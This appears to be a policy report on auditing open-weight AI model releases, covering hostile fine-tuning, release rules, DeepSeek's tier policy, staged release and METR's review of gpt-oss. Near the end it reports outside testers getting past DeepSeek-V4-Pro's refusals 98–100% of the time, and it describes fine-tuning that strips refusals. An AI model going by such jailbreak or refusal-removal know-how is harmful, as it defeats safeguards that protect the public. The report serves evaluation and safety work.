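Companies already retrain and republish each other's models. DeepSeek did this with Qwen and Llama for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. By April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues had listed eight models that other teams had trained from the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled versions. A biology company retraining a model would also have the resources hardest for an attacker to get, including private experimental data and a laboratory to check the model's suggestions.

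In the invented example, a company with $50 million would reach the threshold in about seven months if costs fell threefold a year. That estimate is too pessimistic if most of the company's training doesn't improve the dangerous skill. If only a tenth of the money improved that skill, the relevant budget would be $5 million and the wait would be about 2.7 years, still shorter than the 4.2 years for the attacker with $1 million.

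There is a reasonable case for leaving such companies out of the audit. They decide for themselves what to publish, and they could often have started from a different open-weight model. According to Tse and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice treats a company as the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the original's capabilities or risks, so the company may have to do its own audit. But those rules do not apply everywhere, and the company may not think to test a medical model for its use in weapons. The argument that it could have started from another model is also weak when the new release is much better than the alternatives.

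An auditor can therefore write a second profile, for an honest company that retrains the model. The auditor can fine-tune a copy on legitimate scientific work at two or three budgets and check whether scores on dangerous tasks also rise. If they rise nearly as fast as they did with hostile fine-tuning, the auditor should extrapolate the trend to the budgets of companies likely to want the model.

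### What retesting after release can achieve

Retesting cannot undo a release. If a model proves too dangerous after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues say the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Hosting sites can remove the most dangerous versions, software companies can repair the flaws the model is good at finding, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening. A retest can give them some warning, especially if the auditor finds an improvement before attackers do. It can also persuade the developer to hold back a larger model from the same family.

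The auditor should agree in advance on what will prompt a retest. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest after any material change in areas such as training data, training methods or tools. Once weights are public, the important changes happen elsewhere, and include the release of a stronger model that could act as a teacher, a large improvement in scaffolding, or a popular version retrained for a field such as virology.

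Regular retests also let the auditor replace the borrowed rates with measured ones. In the example, the auditor repeats the $1 million run a year later with the best methods then available. If the cost of a given gain has fallen threefold, the new score should be about 55.4, and if it has fallen sixfold, about 56.3. Telling those scores apart would take a large test and several runs. A score of 60 would mean that the cost had fallen a hundredfold in one year and that the original forecast was far too optimistic.

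For a fair comparison, the auditor has to run the original model again alongside the new version. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the computer hardware shifted one model's score by up to 8 per cent. For small tests, they recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

The number of modified versions is a bigger problem. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved technical challenge, partly because fine-tuning each one for a test takes so much computation. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with less demanding methods, such as multiple-choice tests, since a model that fails these may need no further testing. An auditor could use them to screen the most downloaded versions and save the more demanding tests for any that score higher than the original. Failing the initial screen is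 weaker evidence for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because someone can still fine-tune the version that failed.

Auditors also have to find models derived from the original, and uploaders do not always name the source. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, and others that test whether two models were trained independently. Developers can also watermark the weights before release, though Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat both watermarks and ancestry tests with some effort. These methods work only on copies an auditor can obtain. If a criminal group improves a model and keeps it on its own computers, the first evidence may be an attack. Developers of closed models can see how people use them, so Tse and colleagues suggest watching for misuse of comparable closed models as an indirect sign of what people may be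 doing with open ones.

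## Deciding whether to release the weights

For each dangerous ability, the developer now has the highest score it measured and an estimate of how much other people could later add to that score. It needs a rule for deciding from these whether to release the weights, and it should choose that rule before it sees the scores, for the same reason that it sets the capability thresholds first.

Developers use three main rules. Let *S* be the model's highest measured score, *T* the capability threshold, and *B* the best score of any model that people can already download.

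- Stay below the threshold: publish if *S* < *T*. This rule limits absolute risk, the danger a model poses in itself.
- Add little to what exists: publish if *S* − *B* ≤ *d*, where *d* is the largest increase the developer will accept. This rule limits marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available.
- Keep a safety margin: publish if *S* + *m* ≤ *T*, where *m* is the gap the developer requires between the score and the threshold.

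Suppose the threshold is 60 and the best downloadable model scores 48. The developer accepts an increase of 3 points under the marginal rule, or requires a gap of 5 points under the margin rule. Four models then come out, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

| Model's score | Threshold rule | Marginal rule | Margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 54 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
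| 57 | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| 60 | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |

The threshold rule requires evidence that a score of 60 corresponds to a serious increase in real harm, and the few trials with people are a weak basis for that. The marginal rule avoids this problem, but the auditor has to test rival models with the same elicitation budget, including the same hostile fine-tuning. The margin rule requires the same evidence as the threshold rule, plus an estimate of later gains. If modification after release could add 5 points, the model that scored 57 could reach 62, and the threshold rule would have allowed the release of a dangerous model.

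Choosing the margin is difficult. On a test with 400 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50 by about 5 points in either direction, which could use up the whole margin before anyone modifies the model. A much larger margin would allow for bigger gains from modification, such as the roughly 30 points that DeepSeek's distillation added to one Qwen model's mathematics score. But a margin of 30 here would block any model that scored above 30, including many weaker than the models people already have.

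### Capabilities with no threshold or baseline

An emergent capability may not fit any of these formulas. The developer has no *T* if nobody listed the ability, and no *B* if nobody tested other models for it. A missing baseline is not a baseline of zero, because older models may have had the ability without anyone having looked for it.

The baseline is the easier of the two to supply. An auditor who discovers a new ability can write a test for it and run it on existing open-weight models. If those models fail under the same elicitation budget, the new model adds the whole ability, which is a clear warning under the marginal rule. If they pass, attackers already have access to the ability.

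Setting a threshold takes longer because specialists have to work out what someone could do with the ability. It also happens after the model has a score, which the order of the audit was meant to prevent. Having specialists who have not seen the score set the threshold can help limit the temptation to fit it to the score. The developer can keep the weights private in the meantime.

Margins are also less reliable for emergent capabilities, because an auditor usually estimates *m* from a trend, which may not predict a jump. If results for single steps are improving steadily while most attempts at the whole task still fail, the auditor should base the margin on the single-step results.

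### The case for marginal risk

The best argument for the marginal rule is that withholding a model provides almost no protection if an attacker can download an equally dangerous one, yet it denies researchers and companies the benefits. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They also find that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with those existing capabilities.

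The comparison has to include more than scores. When Thinking Machines Lab decided to publish Inkling, it treated a finding that the model did not advance dangerous capabilities as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether a harmful ability would be easier to use because the model could handle images and sound, was easy to customise or was accessible. For example, a model that scores the same as its rivals but needs a tenth of the hardware could be the first that a small gang can afford to run.

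The main weakness of the marginal rule is that each release raises the baseline for the next. In the table, each model scores only 3 points higher than its predecessor, so the marginal rule approves all four. Together they raise the best available score from 48 to the threshold of 60. Four different companies might have published them, each truthfully claiming that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on this kind of comparison for gpt-oss, also warn of this problem.

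Small tests make a gradual rise in capability harder to detect. With 400 questions per model and scores near 50%, two models have to differ by about 7 percentage points before the difference is clearly more than chance, if their errors are independent. Four developers in a row could therefore each report "no significant difference" from the previous model while scores rose by 12 points overall.

A fixed baseline would help limit the cumulative increase. If developers compared every model this year with the score of 48 that was available in January, and allowed a total increase of 6, they would publish the models that scored 51 and 54 but withhold the one that scored 57. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold. One company's review is not enough if its competitors are responsible for most of the increase,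 so the companies would need to share a baseline and agree on the total increase allowed.

### How fast the baseline moves

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Closed models were improving quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber offence for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the next level up.

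If the gap stays the same, open-weight models will match Astra's cyber ability between January and April 2027. This is a rough extrapolation. The gap might widen if more developers reduce offensive ability, as Tencent tried to do with Hy4, or shrink if outsiders distil better models.

A fast-changing baseline affects the marginal rule most. A model that fails the comparison in December may pass it in June because someone else has released a stronger model, even though the first model's weights and the danger it poses haven't changed.

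Comparing a model with the most capable closed models can also understate its risk. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier and a lighter approach, such as simplified evaluation, for those well below it. But once the frontier has reached Critical, a model well below it can still be High. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank's report on Chinese AI, argues for judging risk by what systems can do as well as by how far behind they are. That seems right for dangerous capabilities, because distance from the frontier shows how much more capable the leading closed models are but is poor evidence that a model is safe.

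### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes how the company puts each new model into one of three tiers in each area by comparing it with two sets of reference models, one made up of open-weight models and the other representing the frontier.

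| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight reference model | Passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis that finds an internally documented safety margin, and committee approval |

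The analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with a red line, which is a level of risk the company will not accept. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release.

The company also assesses its own online service separately from the weights. Exame (2026) points out that approval for one does not carry over to the other, so DeepSeek could offer a model through its website and never publish the files. The tier does not depend on a model's overall ranking, so a model with mediocre general scores could still be L3 in cyber offence. Because nobody can publish a model's weights without its cyber ability, the highest tier in any area in effect decides the conditions for the whole release.

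*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek proposes to publish a model, it will test the model without the safety filters that protect its online service. This corresponds to the test of the unmodified model described earlier and is a sensible minimum. Press accounts of the policy do not mention testing models after hostile fine-tuning.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Before anyone could rely on the removal, it would have to be checked with the recovery tests from the earlier section. DeepSeek has not announced that it is withholding any model.

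The tiers handle some emergent capabilities better than a fixed threshold would. If the new model can do something that no reference model can, it is at the frontier by definition and goes into L3, even if nobody set a threshold for that ability. This works only if the ability belongs to one of the four risk areas and somebody has tested for it.

The tiers also change with the reference models. When a competitor publishes a stronger open-weight model, an L2 model can become L1, and DeepSeek then no longer has to do a red-line analysis. The company's own risk estimates are a partial safeguard against this, because 程 requires DeepSeek to record cumulative as well as marginal contribution, though recording the total does not limit it.

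The policy leaves several other important things open:

- How large the safety margin has to be. 程 names this as a question the whole industry has yet to answer.
- Where the red lines are. DeepSeek says that it bases them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno.
- What elicitation budget the tests need. With a small budget, an L3 model could score like an L2.
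- How outsiders can check the margin, since the company only has to document it internally.

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. Some members will have spent months preparing the model for launch, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, including a summary of test results and its reasons for releasing the model. If the company also reported the size of the margin there, readers could at least compare it across releases.

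Reference scores may also be hard to get. The Actualno article cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. DeepSeek will have to test many of the reference models itself, which it should probably do anyway to give them the same elicitation budget.

### OpenAI and Meta

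The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets absolute capability thresholds. A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. This condition is hard to meet with open weights because users can remove most safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

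That exception adds a marginal-risk test to a rule otherwise based on absolute risk. It is reasonable when withholding the weights would achieve nothing, but it could let the least careful developer in effect set the standard for everyone. OpenAI did not need the exception for gpt-oss because it judged the fine-tuned model to be below the High threshold.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would withhold a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario, and would stop developing one that could uniquely enable it. The word "uniquely" makes the strictest level depend on a comparison with other models. If an attacker could already carry out the plan with another model, a new model that helped just as much would not uniquely enable it, although Meta could still withhold the new model for its uplift.

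### The world the weights enter

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues do not use a single score. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- deployment environment, which covers where and under what oversight people will run the model;
- threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm with it;
- enabling capability, which for open weights means what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by fine-tuning;
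- societal resilience, or how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. A model could therefore be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders but not in one where few do. Since people in any country can download open weights, the developer has to consider the less prepared countries too.

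Tse and colleagues conclude that the capability levels that trigger action should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. For example, a developer might add safeguards to a hosted model at a score of 60 but have to act at 50 for open weights, because account checks and monitoring would no longer limit misuse and every kind of attacker would get access at once. These scores are hypothetical, as the framework gives no figures. It recommends an overall judgement instead of a test for each dimension, so two honest developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

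The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights. The developer restricts or stages the release in the yellow zone and suspends it in the red zone. The green zone is a strict standard if developers apply it as written, because it covers modified versions.

Resilience can also improve. Tse and colleagues allow for raising thresholds as defences improve, and they expect open models to help because defenders can run and adapt them. However, the developer needs evidence that the defences are in place, since a software patch, for example, does not protect hospitals that have not installed it.

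### Releasing in stages

Staged release gives the developer options besides publishing the weights or withholding them. The developer might first give access to selected security researchers, then open a monitored online service, then offer fine-tuning on its own computers, and publish the weights last. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It also wants the stages to move quickly, because lessons about defence go out of date as models improve.

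Each stage can supply evidence that an audit lacks. Thousands of users of a monitored service may find an ability that nobody on the audit team thought to test. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer see how much outsiders can improve the model with their own data while the developer can still stop. For an emergent capability with no threshold, staged release is probably the best response, because it gives specialists time to assess the ability before the decision becomes permanent.

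A staged release can also give defenders a model first, so they can repair some of the flaws it finds before attackers have it. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

Z.AI, the developer that helped write the framework, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. The company then extended access to more users and an online service, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This order was sensible, but a staged release protects people only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. A developer should write down beforehand which findings would do that, or the release may go ahead whatever the tests find.

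Some intermediate options carry nearly the full risk of publishing the weights. One, which Tse and colleagues include, is controlled downloads for approved users, which put copies of the weights outside the developer's control. If 50 organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one will leak them is about 39 per cent. Offering the model through an online service avoids distributing copies, though someone could still steal the weights from the developer.

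### What withholding costs

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies stressed the value of open models to defenders, and Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is a good example. Dario Amodei objected that safeguards are hard to develop, so both sides could be right about the same model.

Withholding the weights would also hurt companies that must keep confidential data on their own machines. Inc. Russia points out that if DeepSeek kept its strongest models closed, business customers could become more dependent on its cloud service. Customers who could not use it would still have open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

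Because of those alternatives, honest users lose less when a developer withholds the weights, but withholding is also less effective against attackers. The benefit lost by withholding a model and the harm it might prevent are both small if a rival's open model is nearly as good, and much larger if the developer's model is far ahead. The letter's general case for open models is therefore of limited use in deciding on a particular release. A developer needs to know what defenders could do with this model that they cannot do with the ones they have, and whether they could do it through a monitored service.

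Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. The developer can publish a withheld model after the next review, and at the pace the UK institute measured, users would probably have a model with comparable cyber capabilities within months anyway. But a developer cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered after its release that this image model could generate child sexual abuse material, and although it was eventually withdrawn, copies still circulate.

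This is a strong reason to wait when the evidence is poor and more testing could improve it, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because no test can eliminate the uncertainty and a permanent ban would lose the benefits of models that are safe. A developer that withholds weights should set a date for the next review and state what would change the decision, such as a completed fine-tuning test, widespread installation of particular patches, or a threshold for the new ability. If a competitor releases a stronger model, the developer should check its baseline, but should not treat the release as evidence that its own model has become safe.

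## Judging whether an audit was good enough

In the last step of an audit, someone who did not run the tests checks whether the results support the decision to publish. That could be a member of the developer's committee, an outside reviewer or, once the weights are out, anyone who reads the model card. Few of these people can repeat the tests, so most have to judge the audit from a written report. A low score means little to them if they don't know how the auditor got it.

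### What to look for in an audit report

The table lists eight things a report should contain. If one is missing, the auditors may have been careless, but the reader should also consider the possibility listed in the right-hand column.

| What the report should give | What its absence can conceal |
|---|---|
| The exact weights tested | The developer changed the model afterwards, or tested a different one |
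| The access the auditors had | They could not fine-tune the model, or saw only what the developer selected |
| The elicitation budget | The score is low because of poor tools, few attempts or a short token limit |
| Scores before and after hostile fine-tuning | Anyone could bring out a dangerous ability after release |
| Refusals counted separately from failures | A capable model declined to answer |
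| The uncertainty of each score | Chance could have kept the score below the threshold |
| The thresholds, and the date the developer fixed them | The developer chose or moved a threshold after seeing the scores |
| Who could stop publication | Nobody outside the launch team could act on a bad result |

An auditor can identify the exact weights it tested by printing a hash of the model's files, a short code that changes if anything in them changes. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the hash and check whether the auditor tested the same weights. The model's name is not enough, because developers may keep changing a model between testing and release, and often publish it in compressed form. OpenAI, for example, stores most of gpt-oss's weights at about 4.25 bits each so that the larger version fits on a single graphics processor.

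A vague description of the elicitation budget can hide a large difference in measured performance. gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the larger version scored 50.4 per cent at the lowest level and 92.5 per cent at the highest, both without tools. OpenAI used the highest level for its hostile fine-tuning tests. An auditor who didn't report the level could present the lower score as the model's ability, and readers couldn't tell that it was measured at low effort.

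Readers should also check that rival models were tested with the same resources. In OpenAI's test of long biology answers, gpt-oss could browse the web but the three rival open-weight models could not. If anything, this exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. If the rivals had the better tools instead, the comparison could hide a real advance by the new model.

Many thresholds come from human experts' scores, and a developer has some choice about which experts to use. On OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, every model beat the expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63 per cent, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, so a developer could truthfully report either that its model outperformed experts or that it did not.

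The expert score can also be uncertain. For TroubleshootingBench, the test based on unpublished laboratory protocols, OpenAI used 36.4 per cent as an indicative threshold. This was the 80th percentile of 12 scientists' scores, or roughly the third-best score, and another dozen scientists might have produced a noticeably different figure. The test has 156 questions, so chance alone can move a model's score near that level by 7 or 8 percentage points either way.

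Tse and colleagues write that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because they depend on whether safety training survives later fine-tuning. They want developers to account for this uncertainty when they report and use these estimates, so a single figure with no range is a warning sign.

### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method for hostile fine-tuning. METR (2025) published its account of the review on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release. The account shows that an outside review can improve an audit and still leave parts of it unchecked.

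OpenAI set the scope of METR's gpt-oss review. Each recommendation had to improve elicitation or add tests, concern catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, but a reader told only that METR had "reviewed" gpt-oss might assume it had done both.

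METR received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. Its reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the people who designed the method. But the draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had first tried the method, and METR does not list access to gpt-oss itself among what it received.

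OpenAI received the reviewers' comments before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. This timing was useful because reviewers who arrive after the results can only criticise them. But METR commented on a plan and later read the published paper, without repeating or observing the tests.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Its own tally of what OpenAI did is as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
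|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| More tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests, so METR thought a model's High rating might depend on this one. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data that resembled it more closely. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. These changes made the low score on protocol debugging much more believable.

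METR also asked OpenAI to measure refusals before and after fine-tuning, and to state which failures came from refusing and which from lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published separate results for a version that it had trained only to stop refusing.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High. It replied that it decides through a holistic process that includes test results, threat models and available safeguards. METR raised the matter again after the study came out, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them.

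Pre-registration means recording a rule before seeing the results, but outsiders can't check that a developer followed a rule they have never seen. Not knowing the rule also makes other decisions hard to judge. For example, OpenAI was advised to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but refused because the test gave information that no other test did. Outsiders can't tell whether dropping it would have changed any model's rating, because they don't know how many tests a model has to pass to count as High.

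METR accepts that permanent thresholds are awkward when developers add new tests. It suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This seems a modest request for a company that has already written its thresholds down.

METR and OpenAI also count the outcome differently. METR writes that, according to the model card, OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the card gives no separate figure for METR. The card reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones, which is impossible.

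OpenAI lists the clarification of its High criteria as done, which may explain why METR counts eight implemented requests rather than the nine it attributes to the card. The counts are a poor measure of quality because a reworded paragraph and a new experiment each count as one. For example, OpenAI's card lists plots of how scores rise with more attempts in both biology and cyber offence, but METR found them for only one test and still counted the request as implemented.

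METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI asked METR to remove a passage comparing the published study with an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. The passage was about OpenAI's response to the request on thresholds, the only urgent request that METR considered unresolved. Readers know about the cut only because METR disclosed it, so anyone reading an outside review should check whether the developer could edit the review.

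### How often developers meet these standards

Few audits of open-weight models give outsiders even this much to examine. In a RAND study, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose a set of approaches, PE1 to PE4, and use it to review how developers evaluated open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one of 37 model families satisfied all of them, and most satisfied none.

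This agrees with what Casper and colleagues found earlier, that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Stephen Casper worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. The RAND result is about how developers test, and does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Incomplete evaluation is so common that a gap in one developer's report is weak evidence that the developer is hiding something.

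RAND counts model families, but the SemiAnalysis figure mentioned earlier, that safety results had been published for 3.6 per cent of 857 Chinese models, counts individual models, so it only loosely supports the same conclusion. The nine companies covered have about 95 models each on average, so the total presumably includes many small or specialised versions. A company could test its main model thoroughly, publish 20 variants without separate results, and still have a very low percentage. It could also test a model and keep the results private. The figure comes from a press account of the analysis and is at most a rough sign of how rarely these companies publish results.

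It is also often unclear who could stop a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the safety organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria, many based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

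SaferAI found it unclear who has the final say or a veto over actions such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. DeepSeek's tiers are at least more specific about who decides, because they require committee approval for the riskier releases. Most of the 12 also scored close to zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, a serious gap for anyone worried about emergent capabilities. SaferAI scored only what companies had written down, so their actual practice may be better or worse.

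### What outside tests after release add

Once the weights are public, outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. Their results come too late to prevent the release, but they can show whether the developer's audit was accurate and give the next developer a baseline.

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, finished assessing it 22 days later. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

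AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its own cyber tasks. It published its testing budget of 70 tasks, five attempts at each, and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Because the token limit was so low, the scores are lower bounds. The comparison between models is more reliable than the scores, and it is more convincing than a developer's own table because two government institutes agree on it.

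SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, and it was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. But SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on Opus 4.7 because that model refused so often, so any claim about how far GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.7 in cyber offence needs other evidence.

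The safety organisation FAR.AI examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which at first seemed excellent at refusing because it turned down every harmful request made directly (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). When the testers tried to get round its safeguards, they succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. These attempts needed little skill and took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The model also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while complying.

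A model card that gave only the refusal rate for direct requests would have been accurate but very misleading. One of the weaknesses was already publicly known from an earlier DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek could have found it with a quick check before release.

Struppek and colleagues worked only through DeepSeek's online service and did not retrain the weights. They measured how easily people could get past the model's refusals, but not how much more capable hostile fine-tuning could make it. CAISI notes a similar limit in its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, which covered only prompt-based attacks. Good results on such tests do not make up for missing fine-tuning results in the developer's audit.

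Capability scores measured by outsiders are a more direct check on the audit. If an outsider scores much higher than the developer did on the same test with a similar budget, the developer's elicitation was probably too weak, and the developer's other low scores deserve less trust. Outsiders can also get scores that are too low. For example, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not perform at its best unless prompts follow a particular format.

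### What the law requires

The law gives readers less assurance than they might expect. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, as *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* explains. According to SaferAI, developers that sign the Act's code of practice must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

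It is less clear how much testing regulators can demand under the Act. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* finds that regulators have little guidance on how much evaluation effort is legally justifiable. Hostile fine-tuning on the scale of the gpt-oss study assumes a seven-figure computing budget, so a developer could argue that such a test is disproportionate, especially for a weaker model. A regulator would have a stronger case if cheaper tests had already shown that the model was close to a threshold.

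California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though SaferAI considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that never committed to testing its models with hostile fine-tuning would not break its framework by skipping that test. SaferAI also found that most companies qualify their commitments to important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes those commitments hard to violate.

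The clearest calls for hostile fine-tuning come from documents with no legal force. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as a requirement for assessing the worst an open-weight model could do, and Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before release. Özcan and colleagues compared the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. A reader therefore cannot assume that anyone fine-tuned a legally released model as an attacker would.
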